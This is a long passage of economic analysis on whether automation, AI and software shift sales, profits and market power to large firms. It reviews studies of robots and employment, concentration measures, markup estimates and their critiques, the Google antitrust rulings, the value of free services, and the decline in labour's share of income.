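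Adopting AI doesn't guarantee growth, and there is less evidence on growth than on adoption. The best-known study is by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson, who inferred American firms' AI investment between 2010 and 2018 from the skills listed on employees' résumés and in job advertisements. According to the review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products, and the growth was concentrated among larger firms. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, adds that these firms also hired more people and that their industries became more concentrated. Because the firms added both products and workers, their growth shows little sign of automation.

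More recent results are mixed. A 2026 study of European and American firms, also covered in *From the firm- to the application-level*, found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% between 2019 and 2024, with the gains concentrated in large firms. Yu and colleagues used a language model to grade how deeply companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American firms, had integrated AI into their business, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11% had integrated it deeply, most of them technology firms. Deeper users did not have higher revenue per employee. In the technology sector, average profit margins over 2016–2025 were 14.4% for firms that did not use AI, 12.4% for those at a middle stage and 17.4% for the deepest users. This pattern would fit a costly period of adjustment followed by higher profits, but perhaps profitable firms find it easier to invest in AI.

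Whether AI favours large firms may depend on how firms obtain it. In a study of China between 2010 and 2020, Lu, Phillips and Yang found that AI raised concentration while cloud computing lowered it, according to *From the firm- to the application-level*. A likely reason is that the cloud lets a small firm rent servers by the hour, which replaces a fixed cost with a running cost, whereas AI in those years usually required a firm to hire specialists and gather its own data. Firms can now rent AI as well, so its effects might come to resemble those of the cloud. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could either raise or lower concentration. Start-ups could use agents to run operations that once needed many employees, but large firms could run far more agents and improve them with data that nobody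 else has. The paper measures neither effect, and it's too early to know which will be larger.

### Why automating firms hire while their industry loses jobs

Many studies find that firms add workers after they automate. Employment in their industries can still fall because rivals lose jobs, as with the two booking companies. In the invented industry above, the large firm hires 80 people when only it has robots, while its rivals cut 150 jobs. A researcher comparing the two groups would see employment rise by 20% at the firm with robots and fall by 25% at the others. More than half of this 45-point gap comes from the rivals' job losses, so the gap overstates the benefit of automation.

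In "Competing with Robots" (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French manufacturers that adopted robots between 2010 and 2015 expanded their workforces at the expense of competitors, while employment in the industry as a whole fell. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, a fall in the price of robots likewise leads firms that use them to hire and firms without them to shrink.

Two other French studies disagree about whether automation is the reason adopters hire. Philippe Aghion and co-authors found that automation raises employment at the firms that invest in it. Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) used the same French data in *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* and concluded that robots reduce employment.

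Bonfiglioli and colleagues followed 57,110 manufacturers from 1994 to 2013, of which 859 imported robots. In a simple comparison, employment is about 11% higher at firms after they adopt robots. But these firms had already been growing faster than others for five years before their first robot arrived, and afterwards their lead in employment gradually faded. A surge in orders probably leads a firm both to hire and to buy robots, so the simple comparison wrongly attributes to robots the jobs that the orders created.

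To isolate the effect of robots, Bonfiglioli and colleagues compared firms by how exposed they were to robots at the start. A firm counts as highly exposed if its industry suits robots and many of its workers do jobs that robots can do, such as welding or painting. Relative to employment growth at firms with few such workers, growth at firms with many was 0.36 percentage points a year lower in industries that suit robots well than in industries that suit them poorly.

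The main dispute is about what counts as automation. Aghion and co-authors measured investment in all kinds of industrial equipment, much of which may help workers more than it replaces them. When Bonfiglioli and colleagues widened their definition to include other machines for lifting, loading and welding, the job losses were no longer statistically significant. Both findings could therefore be correct for the machines each study measured.

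The evidence that robots reduce employment also has a weakness, because the estimated job losses are just as large among firms that never imported a robot. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggest that these firms may have bought robots from French suppliers, but the study's measure of exposure may also reflect something other than robots.

Neither approach can settle what happens to an industry's total employment, because both compare firms with one another. If robots help one firm take customers from another, the second firm no longer shows what would have happened without robots. The answer also depends on where the rivals are. If a French car-parts maker automates and takes orders from a Spanish one, France can gain jobs while Europe as a whole loses them. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo do study rivals, but Bonfiglioli and colleagues note that their study lacks a source of variation in robot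 use that is independent of how the firms were already doing. Some of the pattern could therefore come from firms that were about to grow anyway.

*From the firm- to the application-level* describes a French study of 2018–2020 that found higher employment and sales at firms that used AI, but slightly negative effects where they used it for administrative work. Here too, hiring by those firms could accompany either a rise or a fall in total employment.

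### From factory robots to software platforms

The fixed-cost argument should apply at least as strongly to software as to robots. A manufacturer that doubles its output needs more robots and must replace each one after about 12 years, whereas a program costs almost nothing to copy. Software firms should therefore be able to grow more than any manufacturer without a matching increase in staff.

The measured effects are much harder to apply to large technology firms. None of the robot studies covers search engines, social networks or online marketplaces, where network effects and locked-in users also favour large firms. The 49% figure for American manufacturing can't be used to estimate how much of Alphabet's or Meta's growth is due to automation.

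The manufacturers in these studies mostly buy the automation they use, whereas large technology firms also sell it. When a dental clinic rents booking software, or a small retailer rents server space from Amazon, it gets the benefits of automation without paying the fixed cost. Concentration could then fall among dentists and retailers while rising among their suppliers.

In S&P 500 data, Yu and colleagues found that technology firms that used AI more deeply tended to have larger workforces, but they found little connection between the two at other firms. Fewer than six companies, all in technology, invested heavily in AI infrastructure. Yu and colleagues' explanation is that most other firms buy AI services through the cloud and don't need to build the infrastructure themselves.

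## Whether sales and profits have concentrated, and how much buyers gain

Corporate concentration in the United States was rising long before the software industry existed. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of tax statistics to show that the largest 1% of US corporations owned 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88% over the same period. Sales and net income also became more concentrated, though the records for them cover shorter periods.

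Most of the increase in concentration came before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and afterwards in services, retail and wholesale. Cheap copying of digital goods can't have caused the earlier rise. A broader version of the argument fits the evidence better: any technology with a high fixed cost, such as an assembly line or a stock-control system, favours large firms. Kwon and colleagues don't test that explanation, but they argue that a full account of the recent rise has to fit the earlier one as well.

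For most of the century, large firms took a growing share of business without corporate profitability going up. Net income as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, fell gradually until the 1980s and has risen slightly since.

These figures also cover far more than the technology companies in the news, since the top 1% of American corporations contains tens of thousands of firms. Studies of only the very largest firms, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends.

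### National chains and local markets

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which adds up the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared) and four equal sellers score 2,500.

Whether sales have concentrated can depend on the size of the area measured. Suppose ten equal towns have one independent hardware shop each. Each shop has a local monopoly, so the HHI in every town is 10,000, but each has only a tenth of national sales, so the national HHI is 1,000. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half of each town's sales. The local HHI falls to 5,000 because shoppers now have a choice, while the national HHI rises to 2,750.

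Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2021), in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration*, argue that between 1990 and 2014 concentration rose nationally in most US industries but fell on average within metropolitan areas, counties and ZIP codes, with the fastest falls in the smallest areas. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 78% of employment in the sample. When Walmart opened a store, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration in that ZIP code dropped by 1,500 points. Fewer than one local shop closed for each new Walmart, and the market was still less concentrated seven years later.

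Autor, Patterson and Van Reenen's *Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (2023) repeated the analysis with census records for 1992 to 2017 and found a different result for sales.

| HHI, average across industries | 1992 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| National, sales | 440 | 670 |
| National, employment | 250 | 420 |
| County, sales | 4,120 | 4,460 |
| County, employment | 3,330 | 3,100 |

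Local employment concentration fell only because jobs moved from manufacturing, where a county often has one dominant employer, to services, where it usually has many. If each sector had kept its 1992 share of employment, local employment concentration would have risen. Sales moved between sectors less than jobs did, so that shift was too small to offset the rise in concentration within industries.

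The two studies probably disagree because they used different data. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used a commercial database whose compilers can't force firms to answer and often estimate a shop's sales from its number of employees. Sales estimated this way will tend to follow employment, which did become less concentrated locally. Autor and colleagues have better evidence on sales because they used the census, which firms must answer by law.

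This dispute matters for restaurants and hardware shops but hardly at all for search engines, which have no local market. Online shopping falls in between, since a seller shipping from a warehouse three states away still competes with the shop down the road. Autor and colleagues measured local sales concentration both without online sales and with them spread over each firm's locations, and it rose either way.

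### An industry is not a market

Census industries group products by how firms make them. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2023), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, give the example of drinks containers. Soda cans and paint cans belong to one industry, and plastic bottles and glass bottles to two others, though a soda company can choose between a can and a bottle and has no use for a paint can. One industry code covers mouthwash, sunscreen and hair dye. Software fares no better. As ITIF's *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026) points out, the category "software publishers" puts mobile apps together with desktop operating systems. (ITIF is a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund.)

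Measuring concentration across broad categories can miss both monopolies and competition. If one company sold all the mouthwash in the country and another sold all the sunscreen, each would be a monopolist, but the industry would seem to have at least two competitors. If each then started selling the other's product, buyers could choose between two sellers of each product, but the industry's HHI might not change.

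Benkard and colleagues used a survey that asks about 25,000 Americans a year which brands they buy. They followed 336 narrow product markets from 1994 to 2019, matched brands to their parent companies, and counted imports, which the census leaves out. The typical market was far more concentrated than census figures suggest, but the median HHI, a standard measure of concentration, fell from 2,362 to 2,045. The share of markets above 2,500, which the American merger guidelines of the time called "highly concentrated", fell from 47% to 39%. When they combined the same markets into broad sectors, they found that concentration rose over the same period. Companies seem to have grown by moving into neighbouring products, where they gave buyers another option.

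This is good evidence about markets such as toothpaste and car insurance, but much weaker evidence about large technology firms. The main sample contains only markets that already existed in 1994, which excludes search engines and most of what these companies sell. A wider sample does include search engines and mobile phones, and the overall trend is similar, but we can't infer much about any one market from a median over hundreds. The survey also covers only what households buy. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertisers, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out servers mainly to businesses, so the survey largely omits the markets that matter most for their profits.

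### Estimating markups from company accounts

Markups ought to be a more direct test of market power than market shares. But a markup compares price with marginal cost, which companies don't publish. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, therefore infer markups from what firms spend.

Suppose that when a factory uses 1% more materials, its output rises by 0.8%. If it sold at marginal cost, materials would take up 80% of its revenue. If they take up only 50%, the factory must be charging more than marginal cost, and its markup is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. In general,

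markup = θ × (sales ÷ spending on a variable input)

where θ (theta) is the percentage increase in output from 1% more of the input. The formula assumes that firms minimise their costs and can adjust the input freely. It requires no assumption about how firms compete or how buyers respond to prices, so economists can apply it to thousands of firms at once. Sales come straight from company accounts. For the variable input, De Loecker and colleagues use an accounting line called *cost of goods sold*, which covers materials, production workers' pay and similar expenses, and they estimate θ statistically for each sector and year.

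By this method, the average markup of listed American firms, weighted by sales, rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median firm's markup didn't change. The average rose because the highest markups went much higher and because firms with high markups gained a larger share of sales. This shift in sales accounts for about two thirds of the increase. Profits after overheads and the cost of capital rose from about 1% of sales to 8%.

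Two objections have done a good deal of damage to these numbers.

Markup estimates depend on which costs are counted. Cost of goods sold leaves out selling, general and administrative expenses, such as advertising, sales staff and head offices, which have grown as a share of spending. The booking-software company's markup is 5 if only hosting, card fees and support count as variable costs (they rise in proportion to sales, so θ is 1). If the programmers, the office and everything else are included and θ is kept at 1, the markup is 1.43. ProMarket's *Are Markups Increasing* (2018) reports that the rise in markups since 1980 largely disappears once the variable input includes selling, general and administrative expenses.

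De Loecker and colleagues reply that overheads rose only from 15% to 21% of total cost, less than markups rose, so profits went up too. Neither treatment of these costs can be entirely right, because company accounts combine costs that grow with each sale, such as a salesperson's commission, with costs that don't, such as the chief lawyer's salary. Rising overheads are partly consistent with the winner-take-all account, which predicts that fixed costs will replace marginal ones. But the account also predicts higher profits, which would not follow if the higher markups only covered the extra overheads.

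The other objection is about which firms are in the sample. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu, 2026), a comment that borrows the original article's title, found that the code behind the 2020 results drops 27% of the available observations, which the article doesn't mention. Most of these come from firms that don't report selling and administrative expenses separately, a figure the formula doesn't need. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS are among them. The missing firms tend to have lower markups, and the gap widens over time, so leaving them out makes the average rise faster.

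With those firms restored, markups climb slowly until 2008 and then jump, almost entirely because of finance and insurance. The jump looks like an accounting quirk, since a lender's sales include the interest it receives, while its cost of goods sold usually leaves out the interest it pays. By this method, the mortgage company Fannie Mae had a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without the financial sector, the average markup rises from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

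De Loecker and colleagues replied that a few unusual pharmaceutical firms in the restored sample caused the difference. The critics then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and still found much the same pattern. The rise from 1.21 to 1.61 is therefore not safe to quote unless someone finds a fault in that check.

Part of the original finding holds in the corrected sample. Sales moved from firms with low markups to firms with high ones, and the highest markups rose, though by about half as much as first reported. Markups *within* the average firm fell. *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review by De Loecker and Eeckhout, also attributes much of the rise in markups to this shift in sales. The two sides therefore disagree about whether firms in general have more power to raise prices, but agree that business has moved towards the firms with the widest margins. The winner-take-all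 account depends mainly on that shift, which is also the starting point for research by Autor, Dorn and colleagues on labour's share of income.

### What the large technology firms earn

Nobody needs an econometric model to see that profits have grown at the largest technology firms. The figures below come from the companies' annual reports for their 2015 and 2025 financial years. (Nvidia's financial year ends the following January.)

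| | Net profit, 2015 | Net profit, 2025 | 2025 profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $16bn | $132bn | 33% |
| Nvidia | $0.6bn | $120bn | 56% |
| Apple | $53bn | $112bn | 27% |
| Microsoft | $12bn | $102bn | 36% |
| Amazon | $0.6bn | $78bn | 11% |
| Meta | $4bn | $60bn | 30% |
| All six | $87bn | $604bn | 27% |

The six firms' combined profit grew sevenfold in ten years. They made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 at the end of 2025, up from roughly a tenth at the end of 2015.

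The six companies have a much smaller share of sales than of the S&P 500's value. They sold about $2.2 trillion of goods and services worldwide in 2025. Even if every dollar had come from American customers, that would be around 5% of what American businesses sell in a year. Their weight in the index is larger because they keep more of each dollar of sales as profit, and because investors expect those profits to grow. Those expectations can vanish quickly, as they did for many internet companies in 2000. The index also leaves out private companies and most small ones, so a third of the S&P 500 is a good deal less than a third of American business.

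The technology firms' success has not obviously made American business as a whole more profitable at home. According to ITIF's *Evidence Does Not Suggest Competition Has Declined and Antitrust Policies Need Overhaul*, which takes its figures from the economists Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu, domestic corporate profits were about 10% of GDP in 1960 and 10.8% in 2020. Profits from abroad grew from under 1% of GDP to almost 4%. ITIF offers this as evidence against a decline in competition in the United States, which is fair as far as it goes. But rising foreign profits are also what we would expect from firms that write a product once and sell it everywhere. (Some of the foreign profit may really be domestic, since companies can move patents and other rights to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.)

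### Better firms or blocked rivals

Profits can concentrate in a few companies because those companies are better, or because they keep competitors out. If they are better, their growth should come with lower prices and rising productivity, and other companies should regularly replace leaders that fall behind. If they are keeping competitors out, prices and profits should rise, investment should slow, and the same companies should continue to lead.

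Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon call concentration "good" when it comes from technical progress and "bad" when it comes from barriers to entry, and they think America has had first the good kind and then the bad. In their study of American industries, concentration in the 1990s looks mostly good, with tough price competition and leading firms that became more productive. After 2000, leading firms became more entrenched, and concentration went together with higher prices and weaker investment. This timing doesn't fit a simple story about digital technology well, because concentration turned bad just as the internet was making it easier for new sellers to reach customers. Their evidence covers whole industries, though, and has the same problem with market definition as other work based on industry codes.

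Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, conclude that the evidence on concentration, markups and mergers shows no widespread decline in competition, and that many of the trends probably reflect competition. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviewed studies that follow single industries for decades. The studies suggest that technology was a major influence and give no sign that weak antitrust enforcement increased market power. Baker and Scott Morton dispute both papers, arguing that several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, all indicate that market power has been growing for decades.

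The argument relies on many methods, and it is weaker now that the markup estimates, probably the best known of these, have become much less convincing. But the sceptical papers are less independent than a list of them suggests, because some of them share authors. Yurukoglu co-wrote the product-market study, the comment on markups and, with Shapiro, the survey. Miller also co-wrote the comment.

Even people who accept that markups rose disagree about the harm. In a model by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey, changes in technology and market structure left welfare 9% lower in 2016 than in 1980. Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Markups Too High?*, using a model in which firms do research in the hope of high profits. They attribute most of the rise in markups to weaker competition from small firms. In their model, if small firms had competed as strongly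 in 1995–2005 as they did in 1976–1994, lower markups alone would have made people 5.9% better off. But leaders would have had less reason to innovate, and growth would have been a fifth slower (for example, 1.6% a year instead of 2%), leaving people 8.3% worse off overall.

The contrast comes largely from one modelling choice. Cavenaile and colleagues let the pace of innovation respond to profits, while De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey do not. This matters because even a small change in growth outweighs almost any other effect if it lasts long enough. How strongly research responds to profit is hard to measure. Cavenaile and colleagues also find that innovation rises and then falls as an industry becomes more concentrated, since a company with no serious rival has little reason to innovate quickly. Their result therefore doesn't justify unlimited concentration.

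Turnover among leading firms gives some support to each view. Yahoo, Nokia and MySpace once led markets that people expected them to keep. Nvidia earned less than a billion dollars in 2015 and has since passed Apple. But Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet have been among the most valuable American companies for well over a decade, and Alphabet still gets most of its revenue from advertising. New winners have usually appeared in new markets, such as AI chips, and have seldom taken an old market from its leader.

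### The cases against Google and other platforms

Antitrust trials avoid one weakness of the broad statistics, because a court must define the market before it can find a monopoly. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general internet search. Google handled about nine in ten searches and paid companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine on their devices, spending $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021. The judge also described Google's search engine as the best in the industry.

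Google fits both readings because it attracted users with a better product and then paid to be the default search engine, which kept searches and the data from them away from competitors. A rival with an equally clever design would also have had less revenue to spend on outbidding Google for the default position.

In 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some data with competitors, but let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). State enforcers argue that unless the payments are banned, Google could use the proceeds of past misconduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google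 From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

Google lost a second case in April 2025, when a judge in Virginia found that it had illegally monopolised two markets for the technology that places advertisements on websites. In September 2026 the judge ordered Google to open up its technology but refused to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers, including the Daily Mail and Gannett, are pursuing their own claims.

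In November 2025, Meta won the case in which the Federal Trade Commission had sought to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta no longer had a monopoly, largely because people had turned to TikTok and YouTube. American agencies have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology firms, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

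The Google rulings are the best evidence that a large technology firm has protected its position by unlawful means, though the search ruling could still fall on appeal. They don't establish how much of Alphabet's $132 billion profit depends on that conduct. To work this out, we would need to know how many people would have chosen Google anyway, and it might be most of them.

### How much of the gain buyers keep

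High profits would be less troubling if companies kept only a small share of the value they create. In 2004 the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the gain from new technology in the United States between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest had gone to buyers through lower prices.

In this estimate, innovators kept only about 7% of the gain at first, and their advantage then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors copied them, so after ten years they kept less than 1%. The result depends heavily on the speed of copying. If network effects slowed the shrinkage to 5% a year, an innovator would still keep about 4% of the gain after a decade. Nordhaus's figure is also an average over the whole economy, for a period that ended before Google sold shares to the public or Facebook existed. Even at 2.2%, an invention worth $1 trillion to the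 world would bring its owners $22 billion.

Online shoppers have gained from lower prices and wider choice. Goldfarb and Tucker describe an early comparison of twenty books and twenty CDs across twelve retailers, in which online prices were substantially lower than shop prices. Other researchers found the same for insurance, cars and air fares. In the market for mobile apps, the gain from wider choice more than made up for the lower average quality.

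Free services are harder to value because they have no price. In 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers published estimates based on how much money people would want to give up a service. In one experiment, American Facebook users chose between keeping Facebook and receiving a stated sum to go without it for a month, and the researchers carried out some of the choices. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In surveys without real payments, the median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps.

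The Facebook figure is more credible because it involved real money. It comes to around $450 a year, while Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $84 in 2017. This roughly compares a median with an average, but it suggests that users got about five times as much value as the company took in. The answers about search engines are much less reliable. Few people can imagine a year without any search engine, and the $17,530 figure measures the value of all search engines together. If Google alone disappeared, most people would switch to Bing and lose far less than that.

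A deeper problem with social networks is that someone may want $48 to leave Facebook partly because all their friends are on it. The payment would then measure how much they would dislike being left out as well as how much they enjoy taking part. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth tested this with American college students. They asked how much the students would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and the average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked about deactivating the accounts of most students at the same university, including their own. On average, users were willing to pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

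Many users would therefore rather the platform did not exist, but none of them wants to be the only one to leave. A standard estimate would have counted these students as gaining $59 or $47 from it. The finding covers only college students and two social networks, and it should not be applied to maps or email, because other people's use of those harms hardly anyone. But it means that the high value users place on a social network is poor evidence that they are better off for having it.

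### Consumer gains and incomes

Even if the generous estimates are right and buyers get most of the value, the winner-take-all account could still be true, because it is about who receives profits and wages and who owns the companies. The benefit buyers get from a free map doesn't change any of these. In the travel-agent example, the software that cut the booking fee from $100 to $20 would benefit travellers enormously, while half of the industry's revenue went to the owner of one website.

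Cheaper goods raise living standards, and income statistics can partly capture this gain, because a worker whose wages stay the same can buy more when prices fall. Those statistics mostly miss the value of free services, so stagnant incomes probably understate how much ordinary people have gained. This counts against the more pessimistic versions of the account, although people cannot save the value of a search engine, borrow against it or use it to pay the rent.

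The gains and losses also fall on different people. A travel agent who loses a $40,000 job saves only the same few dollars per booking as every other traveller. Adding up the gains and losses can show that the country gained overall, but not whether the agent did or who received the website's profits.

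## How a shift of sales to large firms lowers labour's share of income

Labour's share of income can fall even if every firm pays its workers exactly as before. It falls when sales move from firms that spend much of their value added on workers to firms that spend little. By the earlier formula, a firm's labour share is α/m, where m is its markup and α is the percentage by which its output rises when it uses 1% more labour.

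To see where the formula comes from, take a firm that sells 1,000 units at $100 each and buys nothing from other firms. If α is 0.7, then 1% more labour yields 7 more units. If the marginal cost of a unit is $80, those 7 units cost $560. A firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will have reached the point where extra output costs the same whether it adds workers or machines, so 1% more labour must also cost $560. The whole payroll is therefore $56,000, or 56% of the firm's $100,000 of value added. The markup is 100/80, or 1.25, and 0.7/1.25 is 0.56. In general,

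payroll = α × marginal cost × output

payroll ÷ (price × output) = α × marginal cost ÷ price = α/m

Suppose that α is 0.7 everywhere, but ordinary firms have a markup of 1.1 and superstar firms a markup of 1.75. Ordinary firms pay 63.6% of their value added to workers, and superstars pay 40%. If the superstars' share of all value added rises from 20% to 40%, labour's share of the total falls from 58.9% to 54.2%, even though no firm has changed its prices, technology or pay.

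Workers as a group need not be poorer. Their total pay would stay the same if the same shift raised total value added by about 9%, which is possible when sales move to more productive firms.

### How tougher competition can have this effect

The example assumes that large firms have higher markups, as most standard models imply. Under the Cournot competition described earlier, a firm with a share s of its market charges ε/(ε−s) times marginal cost. If buyers' price sensitivity ε is 2 and α is 0.7, a firm with a tenth of the market has a markup of 1.05 and a labour share of 66.5%, compared with 1.33 and 52.5% for a firm with half the market.

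In the 2020 model by Autor and colleagues, competition gets tougher, perhaps because shoppers can compare prices online. Each firm then has to cut its markup, which raises its own labour share. But customers also leave the less productive firms for the superstars, whose labour shares are low, and this lowers labour's share overall.

Either effect can be larger. Suppose competition reduces the two markups in the example above to 1.05 and 1.6, so that labour shares rise to 66.7% and 43.8%. If the superstars grow from 20% to 30% of value added, labour's total share rises from 58.9% to 59.8%. If they grow to 40%, it falls to 57.5%. In the model, the outcome depends on how much more productive the best firms are than the rest. Economists usually assume that productivity follows a Pareto distribution, with many unproductive firms and a few very productive ones. Under that assumption, the two effects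 cancel exactly. Labour's share falls only if productivity is more skewed than a Pareto distribution. Nobody can observe the distribution directly, so economists can't determine even the direction of the change from the theory alone.

### The census evidence

Autor and colleagues drew seven predictions from the model:

1. Sales become more concentrated.
2. Labour's share falls most in the industries where concentration rises most.
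3. Much of the fall comes from reallocation between firms.
4. This reallocation is greatest in the industries that are concentrating.
5. Those industries also have the fastest productivity growth.
6. The average markup rises because high-markup firms grow.
7. Other countries have similar trends.

They report support for all seven, using the US Economic Census from 1982 to 2012 and some international data. The result on productivity favours the view that leading firms are better over the view that they have shut out their rivals.

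The link between concentration and labour's share is consistent but small. In manufacturing, when the four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose by 10 points more than in other industries over five years, payroll's share of value added fell by about 1.5 points more. The four-firm share rose by only about 6 points over the whole 30 years in the average manufacturing industry. At that rate, payroll's share would have fallen by less than 1 point, but its share of manufacturing value added fell by 16. Four-firm concentration is a crude measure, because sales can also move to low-labour-share firms outside the top four. Still, the correlation across industries can't explain most of the decline by itself.

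The link disappears when Autor and colleagues measure concentration by employment, as we would expect if the leading firms gain sales without hiring in proportion. The link remains when they allow for imports and for how much capital each industry used at the start.

The case for the theory depends more on a second calculation, which splits the change in labour's share into three parts. The first is the change at the average surviving firm, where the average counts a firm of 20 people as much as one of 20,000. The second, which Autor and colleagues call reallocation, is the change in how strongly large size goes with a low labour share. The third comes from firms that open or close. In manufacturing, total pay and benefits as a share of value added fell by 18.5 percentage points between 1982 and 2012. The average surviving firm's share fell by only 0.2 points, and reallocation accounts for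 nearly all the rest.

Outside manufacturing, the census doesn't record value added reliably, so labour's share is measured there as payroll as a percentage of sales. The figures below are changes in percentage points.

| | Average surviving firm | Reallocation among survivors | Openings and closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
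| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

The shift of sales to large firms reduced labour's share in every sector. In retail and wholesale, a rise in payroll relative to sales at the average firm almost offset this, so labour's overall share hardly changed. This roughly matches the effect of tougher competition in the model, with small shops earning thinner margins and losing customers to chains.

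### How much of the fall is in technology

The large declines are mostly in manufacturing, which shrank from about a fifth of the American economy to an eighth over these years. A fall of 18.5 points there would therefore lower the national labour share by about 3 points. The national accounts, which measure value added in every sector, show declines in all sectors except finance, so the payroll-to-sales figures probably understate the declines outside manufacturing.

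Autor and colleagues classify software and most online services under services, the sector where payroll rose slightly relative to sales, and computers and chips under manufacturing. In the 109 industries they define as high-tech, based on how many workers have technical occupations, the link between concentration and a falling labour share was almost twice as strong as in other industries. This supports the winner-take-all account, but the definition also includes industries such as aerospace and drug making, and the strength of the link doesn't measure how much of the national decline came from high-tech industries.

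The data also stop in 2012, the year Facebook went public. A rough calculation shows how much the largest technology firms could affect labour's share now. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made $604 billion in profit in 2025. After adding estimates of tax, depreciation and pay, their worldwide value added was probably a little over $1 trillion, equal to about 5% of the output of American nonfarm businesses. If all of it arose in the United States, which is certainly an overestimate, and a quarter of it went to workers, labour's share in mid-2026 would have been about 54.3% without the six firms, instead of 52.8%.

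So the six firms' direct effect is at most about 1.5 points. The calculation leaves out the shops and newspapers that lost business to them, and the firms that used their products to replace workers. It also assumes nothing would have taken the six firms' place. But it suggests they can account directly for only a small part of the decline.

### Large firms that change as they grow

"Reallocation" is a slightly misleading name, because the decomposition can count a fall in labour's share as reallocation even when no sales move between firms. For example, ten firms might each have a labour share of 60%, with one of them producing half of all value added. If that firm automates and its labour share falls to 40%, with no change in any firm's sales, labour's total share falls by 10 points, to 50%. The simple average over the ten firms falls by only 2 points. The method attributes the other 8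 points to reallocation because the largest firm now has a lower labour share than the others.

In "The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline" (2021), Matthias Kehrig and Nicolas Vincent examined data on individual manufacturing plants from 1967 to 2012. Over that period, labour's share of manufacturing value added fell from about 62% to 41%, even though the typical plant's labour share rose by about 3 percentage points. Value added moved towards plants with low labour shares, as in the superstar theory. But most of the shift came from plants whose labour share fell while they grew, rather than from plants that already had low labour shares and then grew, or plants that were already large and then cut their labour shares.

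These plants' labour shares usually rebounded within five to eight years, and other plants took their place. While their shares were low, the plants paid normal wages but took in far more revenue per worker, partly because they charged higher prices than similar plants. A factory with a hit product would follow this pattern. Demand surges, the price holds up, and payroll grows more slowly than sales until competitors catch up or the fashion passes.

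This makes it harder to read the manufacturing evidence as the rise of a fixed group of dominant firms. The evidence is about plants, though, and a company might keep its lead by moving from one successful factory to the next. Apple, Microsoft and Alphabet have stayed profitable for longer than eight years. But most of the fall in labour's share that economists have studied in detail took place among manufacturers, whose leaders seem to have been much less secure.

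### Automation in the largest firms

Joachim Hubmer and Pascual Restrepo explain the same pattern without relying mainly on rising markups. In their model, each task a firm automates has a fixed cost, so when machines get cheaper, only large firms automate more, and their labour shares fall. Robots have likewise gone mainly to large manufacturers. Smaller firms keep doing the same tasks by hand and pay less for the machines they already use, so wages become a slightly larger part of their costs. The typical firm's labour share therefore rises even though the overall share falls.

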